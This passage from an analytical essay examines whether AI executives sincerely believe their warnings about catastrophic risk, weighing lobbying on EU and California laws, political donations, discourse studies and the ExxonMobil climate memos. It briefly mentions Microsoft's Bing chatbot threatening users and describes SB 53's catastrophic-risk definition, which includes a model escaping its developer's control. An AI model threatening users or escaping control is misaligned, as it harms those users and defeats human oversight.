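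At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", according to TIME's account of the hearing. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he described OpenAI as founded on the belief that safe AI offers "tremendous possibilities for humanity". That month he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark.

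Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, who reviewed the paper for TIME, summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted of its safeguards but refused when legislators proposed making them a legal minimum. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said the company had used the public benefits of AI to mask its financial interest. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that it supported the EU's goals. A spokesperson added that the company had backed the later decision to create a separate category, with a shorter list of duties, for "foundation models" (powerful systems trained on large quantities of data).

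These positions are compatible, because someone can want licences for future systems that might cause a catastrophe and still think that a program for drafting job adverts needs no special rules. The market had also changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after it sent the paper, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Leufer's complaint is only partly fair, because OpenAI's proposed exemption would have written some of its safeguards into law, but as a way to avoid stricter duties.

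The paper's objections are also weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders feared, because organisations with very different views on AI risk raised similar objections. Microsoft and Google lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) records that the US government warned in an informal diplomatic paper that risk-management duties for all such makers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". Trade associations responded to the same round of proposals with a joint paper, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*.

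OpenAI discussed deepfakes, disinformation, hate speech and hiring, but not catastrophe or loss of control, although it opened by describing its mission as the safe development of AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Three of its staff had met Commission officials that June, and a Commission source told TIME that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like". If the company expected much more dangerous systems soon, it had a reason to propose rules for them in the most comprehensive AI law then under negotiation. Its silence is modest evidence that the people who handled European policy in 2022 didn't think such rules were urgent, though they may just have stuck to the clauses on which officials wanted comments. By 2026 OpenAI was presenting itself as a willing participant in the law, and it promised in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* to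 keep strengthening its approach to compliance.

### The letters on California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to NDTV's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to take "reasonable care" that it didn't cause a catastrophe and to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The state could have sued developers who broke these rules. Companies now had to respond to a specific bill about the kind of danger their executives had described to Congress.

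OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, writing that "we've been clear about our support for federal regulation". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that national rules would serve the country better than a "patchwork of state laws" (OODA Loop, *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). He also said that the bill would harm national security and competitiveness, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

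Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He said the bill asked companies to do the safety testing they had already promised, and that leaving California wouldn't exempt them because the bill covered anyone doing business there. He agreed that a national law would be better but doubted Congress would pass one.

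Google and Meta had sent Wiener their own objections earlier in the summer. Meta, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. A company with that business model would naturally object to this, whatever its leaders believe about the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic wrote in July that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It opposed letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, and wanted to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". It explained that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and that its own safety framework was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous when first applied to a product. In August legislators dropped a proposed state agency, limited the attorney general's power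 to sue before harm occurred and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of "reasonable care". Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain and didn't formally endorse the bill. OpenAI sent its own letter the same day.

Critics saw hypocrisy in both companies. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of alleged broken promises by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Amodei's support for government testing and auditing with Anthropic's lobbying in California. The charge has some merit. In July 2023, Amodei asked senators to require tests and audits during a model's training, and to require the model to pass them before release. He also warned that the science of testing was in its infancy and needed public money, so Anthropic's 2024 argument that the science was immature wasn't new. But Amodei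 had used it to call for building up a testing regime, and Anthropic was now using it to argue against enforcing one yet.

How a company responds to amendments can show whether it objects to a particular bill or to regulation in general. Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 once it had won most of the changes it wanted, and later endorsed a narrower Californian law, SB 53. A company that opposed all regulation would more likely have found new objections. OpenAI wrote after the amendments and still opposed SB 1047 because it was a state law rather than a federal one, which no amendment could change. This position was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, but it would also have suited a company that wanted no binding rules and knew that Congress was unlikely to pass any.

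Anthropic's support is only weak evidence that the company was worried. By August the bill mostly required the kind of safety plan that Anthropic already published, so complying would have taken relatively little extra work. An unworried company in that position might have supported the bill to please its staff or to burden competitors. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

### Three answers to the White House

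In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what an AI Action Plan should include to strengthen American leadership and avoid burdensome requirements. This gave OpenAI and other developers a chance to describe the federal rules they wanted. More than 10,000 people and organisations replied. The table summarises what three developers emphasised that March.

| Company | Dangers it stressed | When powerful AI might arrive | Main requests |
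|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China catching up; state laws holding back American developers | Soon, without a date as specific as Anthropic's | A voluntary federal partnership with relief from state AI bills; freedom to train on copyrighted work; more infrastructure |
| Anthropic | Biological weapons and other threats to national security; theft of models | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Government capacity to test models; tighter controls on chip exports; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |
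| Google | Regulation that damages innovation and competitiveness | No forecast | National rules that override state laws on the most advanced models; copyright exceptions for training; lighter export controls |

Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. It also reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. The report about Claude is better evidence that Anthropic's staff had seen something troubling than a general warning would be, because it described test results, didn't flatter the product, and was submitted to a federal office, where a knowing lie could be a crime. The forecast is useful because anyone can check it once the date arrives. But both claims supported Anthropic's request for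 export controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips and had the opposite interest, accused Anthropic weeks later of telling "tall tales" about smuggling.

In its 2025 response, Google complained that "AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks". Its position had barely changed since June 2023, when it told the Commerce Department, under an administration with very different aims, that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields and that the country didn't need a new AI regulator. The 2025 response therefore doesn't look tailored to its audience.

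OpenAI's requests had changed much more. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. In March 2025 it offered the government a voluntary partnership in exchange for relief from 781 AI-related state bills. Both were written replies to federal consultations, so a difference in format can't explain the change.

Altman's testimony changed in the same direction. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, Goldman (2025) compared his appearances before Senate committees in 2023 and May 2025. He mentioned AI safety dozens of times in the first, but references to it were largely absent from the second, where he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The Washington Post reported that he also said it would be "disastrous" to make companies seek government approval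 before releasing powerful models, although a licensing agency of the kind he had proposed two years earlier could have required such approval.

Altman's two public positions do contradict each other, unlike those in OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act, but the contradiction doesn't show which was closer to his private view. He told the senators that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January that rivalled OpenAI's, so he could sincerely have concluded that delay had become more dangerous. The senators had also called the hearing to discuss competition with China, as Goldman acknowledges, and would have asked about safety less often than in 2023.

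OpenAI had also changed. By the summer of 2024 half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, and by the time of the hearing nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales. The people whose fears had supported the 2023 proposal may no longer have been there to influence the 2025 one. But each proposal also suited the government that received it, and someone who knew only the politics of each year could have predicted OpenAI's requests fairly well. Both sets of requests are therefore weak evidence of what its leaders believed, including the 2023 set, which expressed more alarm.

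### The evidence companies give regulators

Companies can also influence officials through the evidence they supply. Scholars call it "information capture" when a regulated industry controls a decision by providing most of the technical information behind it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was happening with AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 US agencies. They discarded comments shorter than two pages and near-copies from organised campaigns, which left 2,664, including 709 from businesses. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against 101 documents they had labelled by hand.

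In comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, and a typical business comment cited 83% fewer research articles and 94% fewer legal sources than websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the formal argument to the groups that represent them.

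About half of businesses' comments cited the company's own work at least once, which wasn't reliably different from the share for other groups. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities, produced 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues therefore doubt that industry as a whole captures regulators through public comments, and think the risk comes from a few organisations of various kinds that repeatedly promote their own work.

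The study's results don't support the claim in its discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the research that businesses cited, 16% was their own, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses stand out only in the kind of work they chose, since 64% of those citations were to papers that hadn't yet passed peer review. The study probably undercounts self-citation by businesses, because it identifies authors more reliably for research articles than for websites, which businesses prefer.

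Counting citations also can't show what a company withheld. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. They warn that demanding more evidence before regulating, a tactic long used by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, can protect companies that control much of that evidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A company that echoes this demand could sincerely doubt the danger, or it could know that it already holds the evidence.

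For the same reason, a company reveals more about what it believes by volunteering evidence against its own product than by citing many papers. Anthropic did this in its report to the White House about biological weapons. The study can't show how common such admissions are, because it recorded what commenters cited but not the points they were making. It also groups AI developers with every other business that commented.

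### Paying for a policy

Companies and their executives now spend far more on elections than OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group wants a single national framework in place of state laws, and campaigned against congressional candidate Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into groups of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

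Both donors gave public-spirited reasons. Brockman told WIRED that his political giving served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Anthropic said the rules it favoured would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. Critics can reply that large companies cope with scrutiny more easily than small ones.

A donation is good evidence of what the donor wants, because few people give millions of dollars to elect legislators who will pass laws they dislike. A lobbying disclosure does not show which outcome a company wants. Donations can also clarify a vague public position. If a company says that it supports "sensible regulation" but funds campaigns against every candidate who proposes any, readers can infer that it considers little or no regulation sensible.

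A political donation is much weaker evidence of why the donor wants a policy than of which policy the donor wants. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in the month it made its donation. If friendlier legislation raised that value by 0.01%, the company would gain $38 million, nearly twice what it gave. The donation could therefore be worthwhile whether or not the company feared AI. The opposing donations are just as ambiguous. Brockman might think the dangers of AI are small, or that they are large and a patchwork of state laws would let a less careful country reach powerful AI first.

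A donation would be stronger evidence of belief if the policy clearly put the donor at a disadvantage to its competitors. A company that isn't worried has little reason to fund a rule that would delay its own best model and leave others free to release theirs. The safeguards that Anthropic supports would apply to all the largest developers, so its donation doesn't meet this test. Brockman's doesn't either, because OpenAI would save money if the states passed fewer laws.

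### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national AI safety rules. The company had preferred national rules to state ones since at least 2024, but its support for making them mandatory was new. Eighteen months earlier, it had offered the White House a voluntary arrangement.

The change came after a summer of alarming incidents, and OpenAI's leaders may have become more worried, as Amodei says he did. Those incidents also made new regulation more likely, and a company that expects rules anyway has good reason to help write them. A single national law would spare it from dealing with many different state laws. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to make the same call even if its leaders were no more worried than before.

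OpenAI's response to the details of the eventual bill will help to distinguish between these explanations. If the company mainly wants relief from state laws, it should lose interest in a federal bill that leaves them in place. If its leaders now think that voluntary safeguards are inadequate, they should support such a bill anyway and object if legislators weaken its testing requirements. Brockman's donations are also evidence, since some of the candidates he helps to elect will vote on the bill.

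## Language studies of speeches and safety documents

OpenAI's leaders will reveal more about their aims once Congress has a bill to amend, but they and their competitors have already written a great deal about safety. Some researchers study the wording of such texts for clues to what the writers believe. Discourse scholars examine what a text assumes and whom it presents as being in charge. Finance researchers have gone further and trained statistical models to identify executives who mislead investors.

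### How companies write about safety

Critical discourse analysis is a method of reading texts for their assumptions and the power relations they support. In the linguist Norman Fairclough's version, the analyst describes a text's vocabulary and grammar, interprets how its author produced it and how readers may understand it, and then explains why people in that position write that way. OpenAI has written that "society must have time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". An analyst might notice that in this sentence society does all the adjusting and nobody decides whether to develop more capable AI.

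In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) applied the method to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 25 results from each. The 75 documents were 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. The researchers labelled passages with codes such as "developer responsibility" and "enforcement limitations". Two of them tested and revised the codes on random samples before one coded the whole set. They then compared patterns across documents and looked for omissions.

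The companies wrote at length about responsibility, which they divided among developers, users, governments and citizens. They were much less clear about accountability, meaning who must answer for harm that has already happened. They welcomed outside oversight but asked for little of it. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. All three companies described safety as a process that continues after release because, as OpenAI put it, "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Anthropic compared its tests to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft.

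De and colleagues conclude that the companies present themselves as the natural stewards of AI, and that their talk of participation often masks merely symbolic engagement. The documents support the first conclusion better than the second. Anthropic said that burdensome rules could discredit the regulation needed to prevent a catastrophe, which a founder could have written out of terror of AI or only out of dislike for regulation. The researchers acknowledge that they read only public texts and that their method is interpretive. Their collection also mixes periods, with OpenAI's 2018 charter alongside pages from 2025, so it can't show whether a company's position changed.

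### Executives' essays before and after ChatGPT

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for change over time in 14 texts from 2017 to 2025. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He identified 19 executives and investors with power over AI, found 32 substantial texts by them, and chose two from each of the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

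Pérez-Urbina coded individual sentences and calculated two scores from the codes. In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress, each with a weight of 2, and four that put efficiency first, each with a weight of 1. These rates of three and two sentences per 1,000 words give 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Replies to critics that also support the doctrine add 2 points, for a total of 10 in its favour. If the text also has 5 points against the doctrine, its "adherence" is 10 − 5 = 5. Its "balance" is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, 5/15 or 0.33, on a scale from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

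The scores measure faith in technology, which is different from a lack of fear. Acknowledging a risk counts one point against the doctrine, and proposing a technical remedy counts two points for it. An engineer who wrote one sentence warning that AI might kill everyone and another calling for more technical safety research would score as a mild believer.

Ten of the 14 texts combined visions of a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable source of progress. In 13 of them, the author acknowledged some risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. In the other, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen acknowledged no concerns. Pérez-Urbina calls the move from risk to technical remedy insidious because repeating it makes other remedies seem impractical. But people sincerely worried about a technology would also tend to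 follow a warning with a proposal for fixing it.

Five of the seven authors scored higher on adherence in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai argued in the *Financial Times* in 2020 that AI should be regulated, and wrote in 2025 that good policy deals with risks "without stymying innovation". Suleyman moved in the opposite direction. Pérez-Urbina attributes the general shift to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and politics. US vice president JD Vance, for example, said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss opportunity rather than safety.

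He warns that such differences may instead be "strategic discursive adaptations tailored to different communicative contexts", and that his scores don't measure anyone's beliefs. His choice of texts makes this problem worse. Where he could, he picked two different kinds of text for each author, such as a newspaper article and a blog post, so the venue often changed along with the date. Altman went from moderately to extremely favourable between a *Washington Post* article in July 2024 and an essay on his own website that September, but his convictions are unlikely to have changed that much in two months. Amodei's first text is a speech to governments at a safety summit about Anthropic's safety framework, and his second is a long essay about how good life with AI could be, so the subjects alone would produce different scores. Matching the subject and date, as in the comparison of Anthropic's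 prospectus with its other statements, removes some of this difficulty.

Pérez-Urbina also notes that 18 of the 19 did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, which he takes as a sign that they disagreed with the safety concern that then dominated debate. However, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, all on his list, signed the statement on the risk of extinction two months later. People who fear the technology may still decline to call for a pause because they doubt it would work or do not want to stop their own projects.

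Insincerity is a mismatch between what people say and what they believe, and discourse analysts can observe only what people say. Their work is more useful for identifying messages tailored to an audience. Pérez-Urbina began by working out whom each author was trying to persuade, which indicates what the author may have wanted to emphasise. De and colleagues' finding about accountability likewise suggests asking a company who would be held responsible if its model caused harm.

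### Detecting deception in earnings calls

Finance researchers can sometimes learn later that an executive told investors something false, because companies must correct, or "restate", accounts that turn out to be wrong. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, used these corrections to study the quarterly calls on which executives present their results and answer analysts' questions. They extracted 17,150 sets of remarks by chief executives and 16,032 by chief financial officers from 29,663 transcripts of calls by US companies from September 2003 to May 2007.

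The study labelled an executive's remarks deceptive if the company later restated that quarter's accounts and the restatement looked serious. "Serious" has no agreed definition, so the study tried four.

| Definition | What made a restatement count | Chief executives' remarks labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Nontrivial | A weakness in financial controls, a late filing, a change of auditor or a special notice to the SEC | 13.6% |
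| Accounting issue or irregularity | An error in revenue or core expenses of a kind that tends to hurt the share price, or any irregularity as defined below | 9.5% |
| Irregularity | The company's own mention of fraud or irregularity, an investigation, or a class action | 7.9% |
| SEC enforcement | An SEC enforcement notice alleging fraud or material misstatement | 1.6% |

Larcker and Zakolyukina then counted words in categories that psychologists have linked to lying, such as references to oneself, hesitations and expressions of emotion. They trained a statistical model on nine tenths of the remarks, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. They measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen deceptive set of remarks a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the models beat that by 6 to 16 percentage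 points. The models for financial officers achieved about 57% on the loosest definition of deception and 66% on the strictest.

This effect is real but too weak to identify lies reliably. In Language Log's *Linguistic Deception Detection*, a linguist highly praised the 2010 version of the study but showed that its accuracy would be little help in judging a single call. For chief executives of financial firms, the model classified 64% of remarks correctly. Only about 10% of the remarks were deceptive, so labeling every remark truthful would have been right almost 90% of the time. Only about 14% of the remarks that the model flagged as deceptive actually were. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, little more than that of the voluntary warning in the invented example of the worried firm.

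The verbal signs also varied between speakers. Deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words and fewer words expressing anxiety, while deceptive financial officers used more negations. Both groups referred more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know", but this link to deception disappeared when the researchers compared executives' speech with their own earlier speech. Larcker and Zakolyukina add that counting words ignores context, and that they can't be certain the executives knew the accounts were wrong.

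The model might give strange results when applied to statements about AI. An executive who warns about extinction uses many anxious words because the subject requires them. The model would tend to score those words as a sign of honesty, even if the executive had invented the fear to impress investors.

Retraining the model on statements about AI safety would require a labelled set, and nobody has one. AI forecasts have no equivalent of an accounting restatement. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may have been right even if no catastrophe happens. If he calls a model safe and it later causes a disaster, he was wrong but may have believed what he said. The sample would also be tiny, because only a handful of people run the companies that build the most advanced models. Larcker and Zakolyukina had 274 deceptive sets of remarks by chief executives even under their strictest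 definition.

Larcker and Zakolyukina studied conference calls partly to avoid formal filings, which people other than the executives write and edit. For the same reason, interviews and live testimony would suit a study of AI developers better than safety documents. Researchers might be able to use internal messages to label a few public statements as sincere or insincere. Those labels could help test a method, but there would be too few to train one.

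### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics say that warning about AI's dangers is a sales technique. A company that warns its product might overpower humanity also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning is free, attracts idealistic researchers and makes the company look more responsible than its competitors. It may also draw legislators' attention to distant dangers and away from privacy, bias and misinformation, where rules would cost the company money now. The critics could be right even if the warning is true, since an executive could believe it and still repeat it mainly because it sells. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has questioned the credibility of people who move from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

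In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out a version of this criticism as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, and turns both companies' messages and legislation towards the future. If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The philosophers accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry.

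Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the debate. The point about causation is still a good one, but it concerns effects, and the marketing claim is also about motives. An executive might profit from a sincere warning, or fail to attract investors with a warning meant to do so.

The timing of the earliest warnings is better evidence of motive. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to advertise then, since OpenAI was founded that December and released ChatGPT almost seven years later. But OpenAI's founding emails show that he was soon looking for donors and researchers for a laboratory that promised to make AI safe, and a frightening essay could have helped attract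 them.

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down fears about AI, which would be surprising if fear helped to sell it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, calls the precautionary principle an enemy. Musk is the main exception. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. This suggests that Zuckerberg, at least, privately thought fear was bad for business.

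Critics can answer that newcomers and established companies sell in different ways. Microsoft's customers want reliable software, while a laboratory without revenue has to convince investors and recruits that it might change the world. The large companies' dismissals are therefore strong evidence against the idea that fear benefits the whole industry, but weaker evidence against the idea that it helped OpenAI and Anthropic when they were small.

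Warnings also invite regulation, which most companies dislike. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 weakens the claim that its warnings were marketing meant to obtain strict rules that would hold back its competitors. It is consistent with the claim that OpenAI issued the warnings to look responsible and expected no strict rules to follow.

Executives could plausibly have held a sincere fear of catastrophe and expressed it more strongly to some audiences than to others. On this evidence, they are unlikely to have invented the fear to advertise a product.

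### Altman's statements since 2015

Altman has spoken about the danger for long enough that this suspicion can be tested. The table lists some of his best-known statements, followed by OpenAI's recent policy position.

| Date | Setting | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | His own blog, before OpenAI existed | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
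| June 2015 | A public remark while he was helping to found OpenAI | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", but there will be great companies first |
| May 2023 | US Senate | AI offers tremendous possibilities, and the most powerful systems should need a licence |
| Late 2023 | An interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
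| September 2024 | His own website, in *The Intelligence Age* | AI will bring shared prosperity; the one harm he specifies is to jobs |
| May 2025 | US Senate | Regulation should be sensible and not slow the country down |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's policy position | The United States needs mandatory national safety rules |

Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to. Calling something "the greatest threat" ranks it against other dangers, while "I don't think we're all going to go extinct" means only that extinction is less likely than not. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% could consistently say both. The June 2015 remark does contradict the later interview, but the line about great companies suggests that he was half joking. His choice of topics has changed more clearly. His 2015 essay opened with the danger of extinction, but he left it out of *The Intelligence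 Age*.

He may have learned something reassuring. Chatbots mostly do what their users ask, which fewer people expected in 2015, but this is poor evidence of how a machine far more intelligent than its makers would behave. If evidence changed his mind, he should be able to say what it was, and the incidents of summer 2026 should have made him more worried again. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is consistent with renewed worry, though the company had other possible motives.

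Commercial pressure could also explain the change. Altman now has to think about investors, lawyers and regulators, who mattered much less when he was writing a personal blog. OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round nine days after he published *The Intelligence Age*. Amodei published his own optimistic essay that October, partly in response to his reputation as a pessimist, and Anthropic had also grown rapidly. If pressure does explain the change, Altman should have remained alarmed in private after he stopped sounding alarmed in public.

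His harshest critics suggest that he exaggerated his fear in 2015 to attract support and dropped it when reassurance became more profitable. If so, his private messages from 2015 should be calculating or calm. Alternatively, he may have talked himself out of a sincere fear because it is uncomfortable to believe that your own company might end the world. In that case, his recent private messages should be as cheerful as his essays.

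All four explanations predict roughly the same public statements, so reading more of Altman's essays and speeches won't show which are correct. The rapid change that Pérez-Urbina measured in 2024 suggests that audience and occasion account for some of the difference. Altman's February 2015 essay is probably the best public evidence of what he believed at the time, because he had no investors in an AI company to satisfy, but it is much weaker evidence of what he believes now.

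### California's ban on false statements

California has since made it riskier for developers to make some statements about AI risk that they don't believe. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which gives researchers dated texts to compare.

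The law also forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model might help someone build a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

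That fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, but a lawsuit could also expose internal records and damage its reputation. De and colleagues had found companies vague about who would answer for harm. SB 53 makes developers answerable for false statements, though not for the harm itself. The ban covers only statements about risk from a developer's own models, so general essays about future superintelligence, like Altman's in 2015, would probably fall outside it. It covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a company could also break the law by inventing an alarming test result to impress investors.

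An exception protects statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for a model that is both skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods. The company releases a model with strong hacking skills without those safeguards, and says it has followed its framework because the model can't work alone for long enough. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, what the staff believed when they assessed the model, and whether they had good grounds. Its finding about what they believed would depend largely on internal messages and test records.

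SB 53 protects a statement only if it is both honest and reasonable, so a court could rule against a developer that sincerely believed something unreasonable. Rulings under the law would therefore be imperfect labels for deception, much as restatements are in finance. Changes in the wording of safety frameworks after January 2026, when the law took effect, could also result from closer editing by lawyers.

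## Internal records released by courts and leaks

Messages between colleagues would matter in a case under SB 53. Comparing them with the company's public statements is also the most direct test of sincerity available. AI developers have released too few records for a systematic study of this kind, for which the usual model is a study of an oil company.

### ExxonMobil's memos and advertisements

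In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon papers showing that the company had studied global warming since the 1970s. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, accused them of cherry-picking and invited people to read the documents for themselves. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil. The sample included 32 internal papers, 22 of which ExxonMobil had supplied, and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion columns, from the *New York Times*.

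The two researchers checked whether each document presented climate change as real and human-caused, as serious, and as solvable. For the first question, they marked passages that acknowledged or doubted human-caused warming, then gave the whole document one label. One researcher coded every document, and both independently coded a random 36 and agreed on 89% of the labels.

They also allowed for the state of the science, since a company that doubted global warming in 1980 may only have been careful. They excused doubts about whether the planet was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about human causes in documents up to 1995, the years when the UN's climate panel accepted each point. The percentages below are shares of the documents that took a position.

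| Documents | Number | Period | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Doubted it without excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | Nearly all before 1990 | 20 | 80% | 5% at most |
| Peer-reviewed articles | 72 | 1982–2014 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications, such as speeches | 47 | 1980–2014 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 1989–2004 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

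Seven internal papers discussed the possibility that limits on emissions would make some coal or oil unusable, but none of the advertorials did. Doubt that the world could solve the problem at an acceptable cost appeared in 64% of the advertorials and 9% of the internal papers.

The 80% figure for internal papers depends on not counting early doubts against them. When those doubts are counted, 61% of the papers both acknowledged human-caused warming and expressed doubt about it, 22% only expressed doubt and 17% only acknowledged it. In a 1982 briefing, for example, Exxon's staff estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but added that nobody had unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. Most of the advertorials expressed only doubt.

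The table also compares internal papers from the 1980s with advertisements that ran mostly in the 1990s. A company can change its mind in ten years, though the evidence for warming had become stronger by then. A few documents are closer in date. In 1995 Mobil helped write an industry coalition's primer, which rejected the arguments of climate contrarians, and in 1997 alone the *New York Times* carried nine advertorials expressing doubt. Exxon had already proposed in its 1988–9 communications plan to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The plan is better evidence than the percentages that the company tailored its message to its audience, because staff wrote down their intentions before the advertisements appeared.

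### The objection about selection

ExxonMobil's vice president for research, Vijay Swarup, published a reply in the same journal. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), he argued that Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" the advertorials, and that the study tried to show inconsistency by comparing Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal papers, although the companies were separate until 1999. He also cited a critical review of the study. InsideClimate News has a stake in the dispute because its reporters published many of the internal papers.

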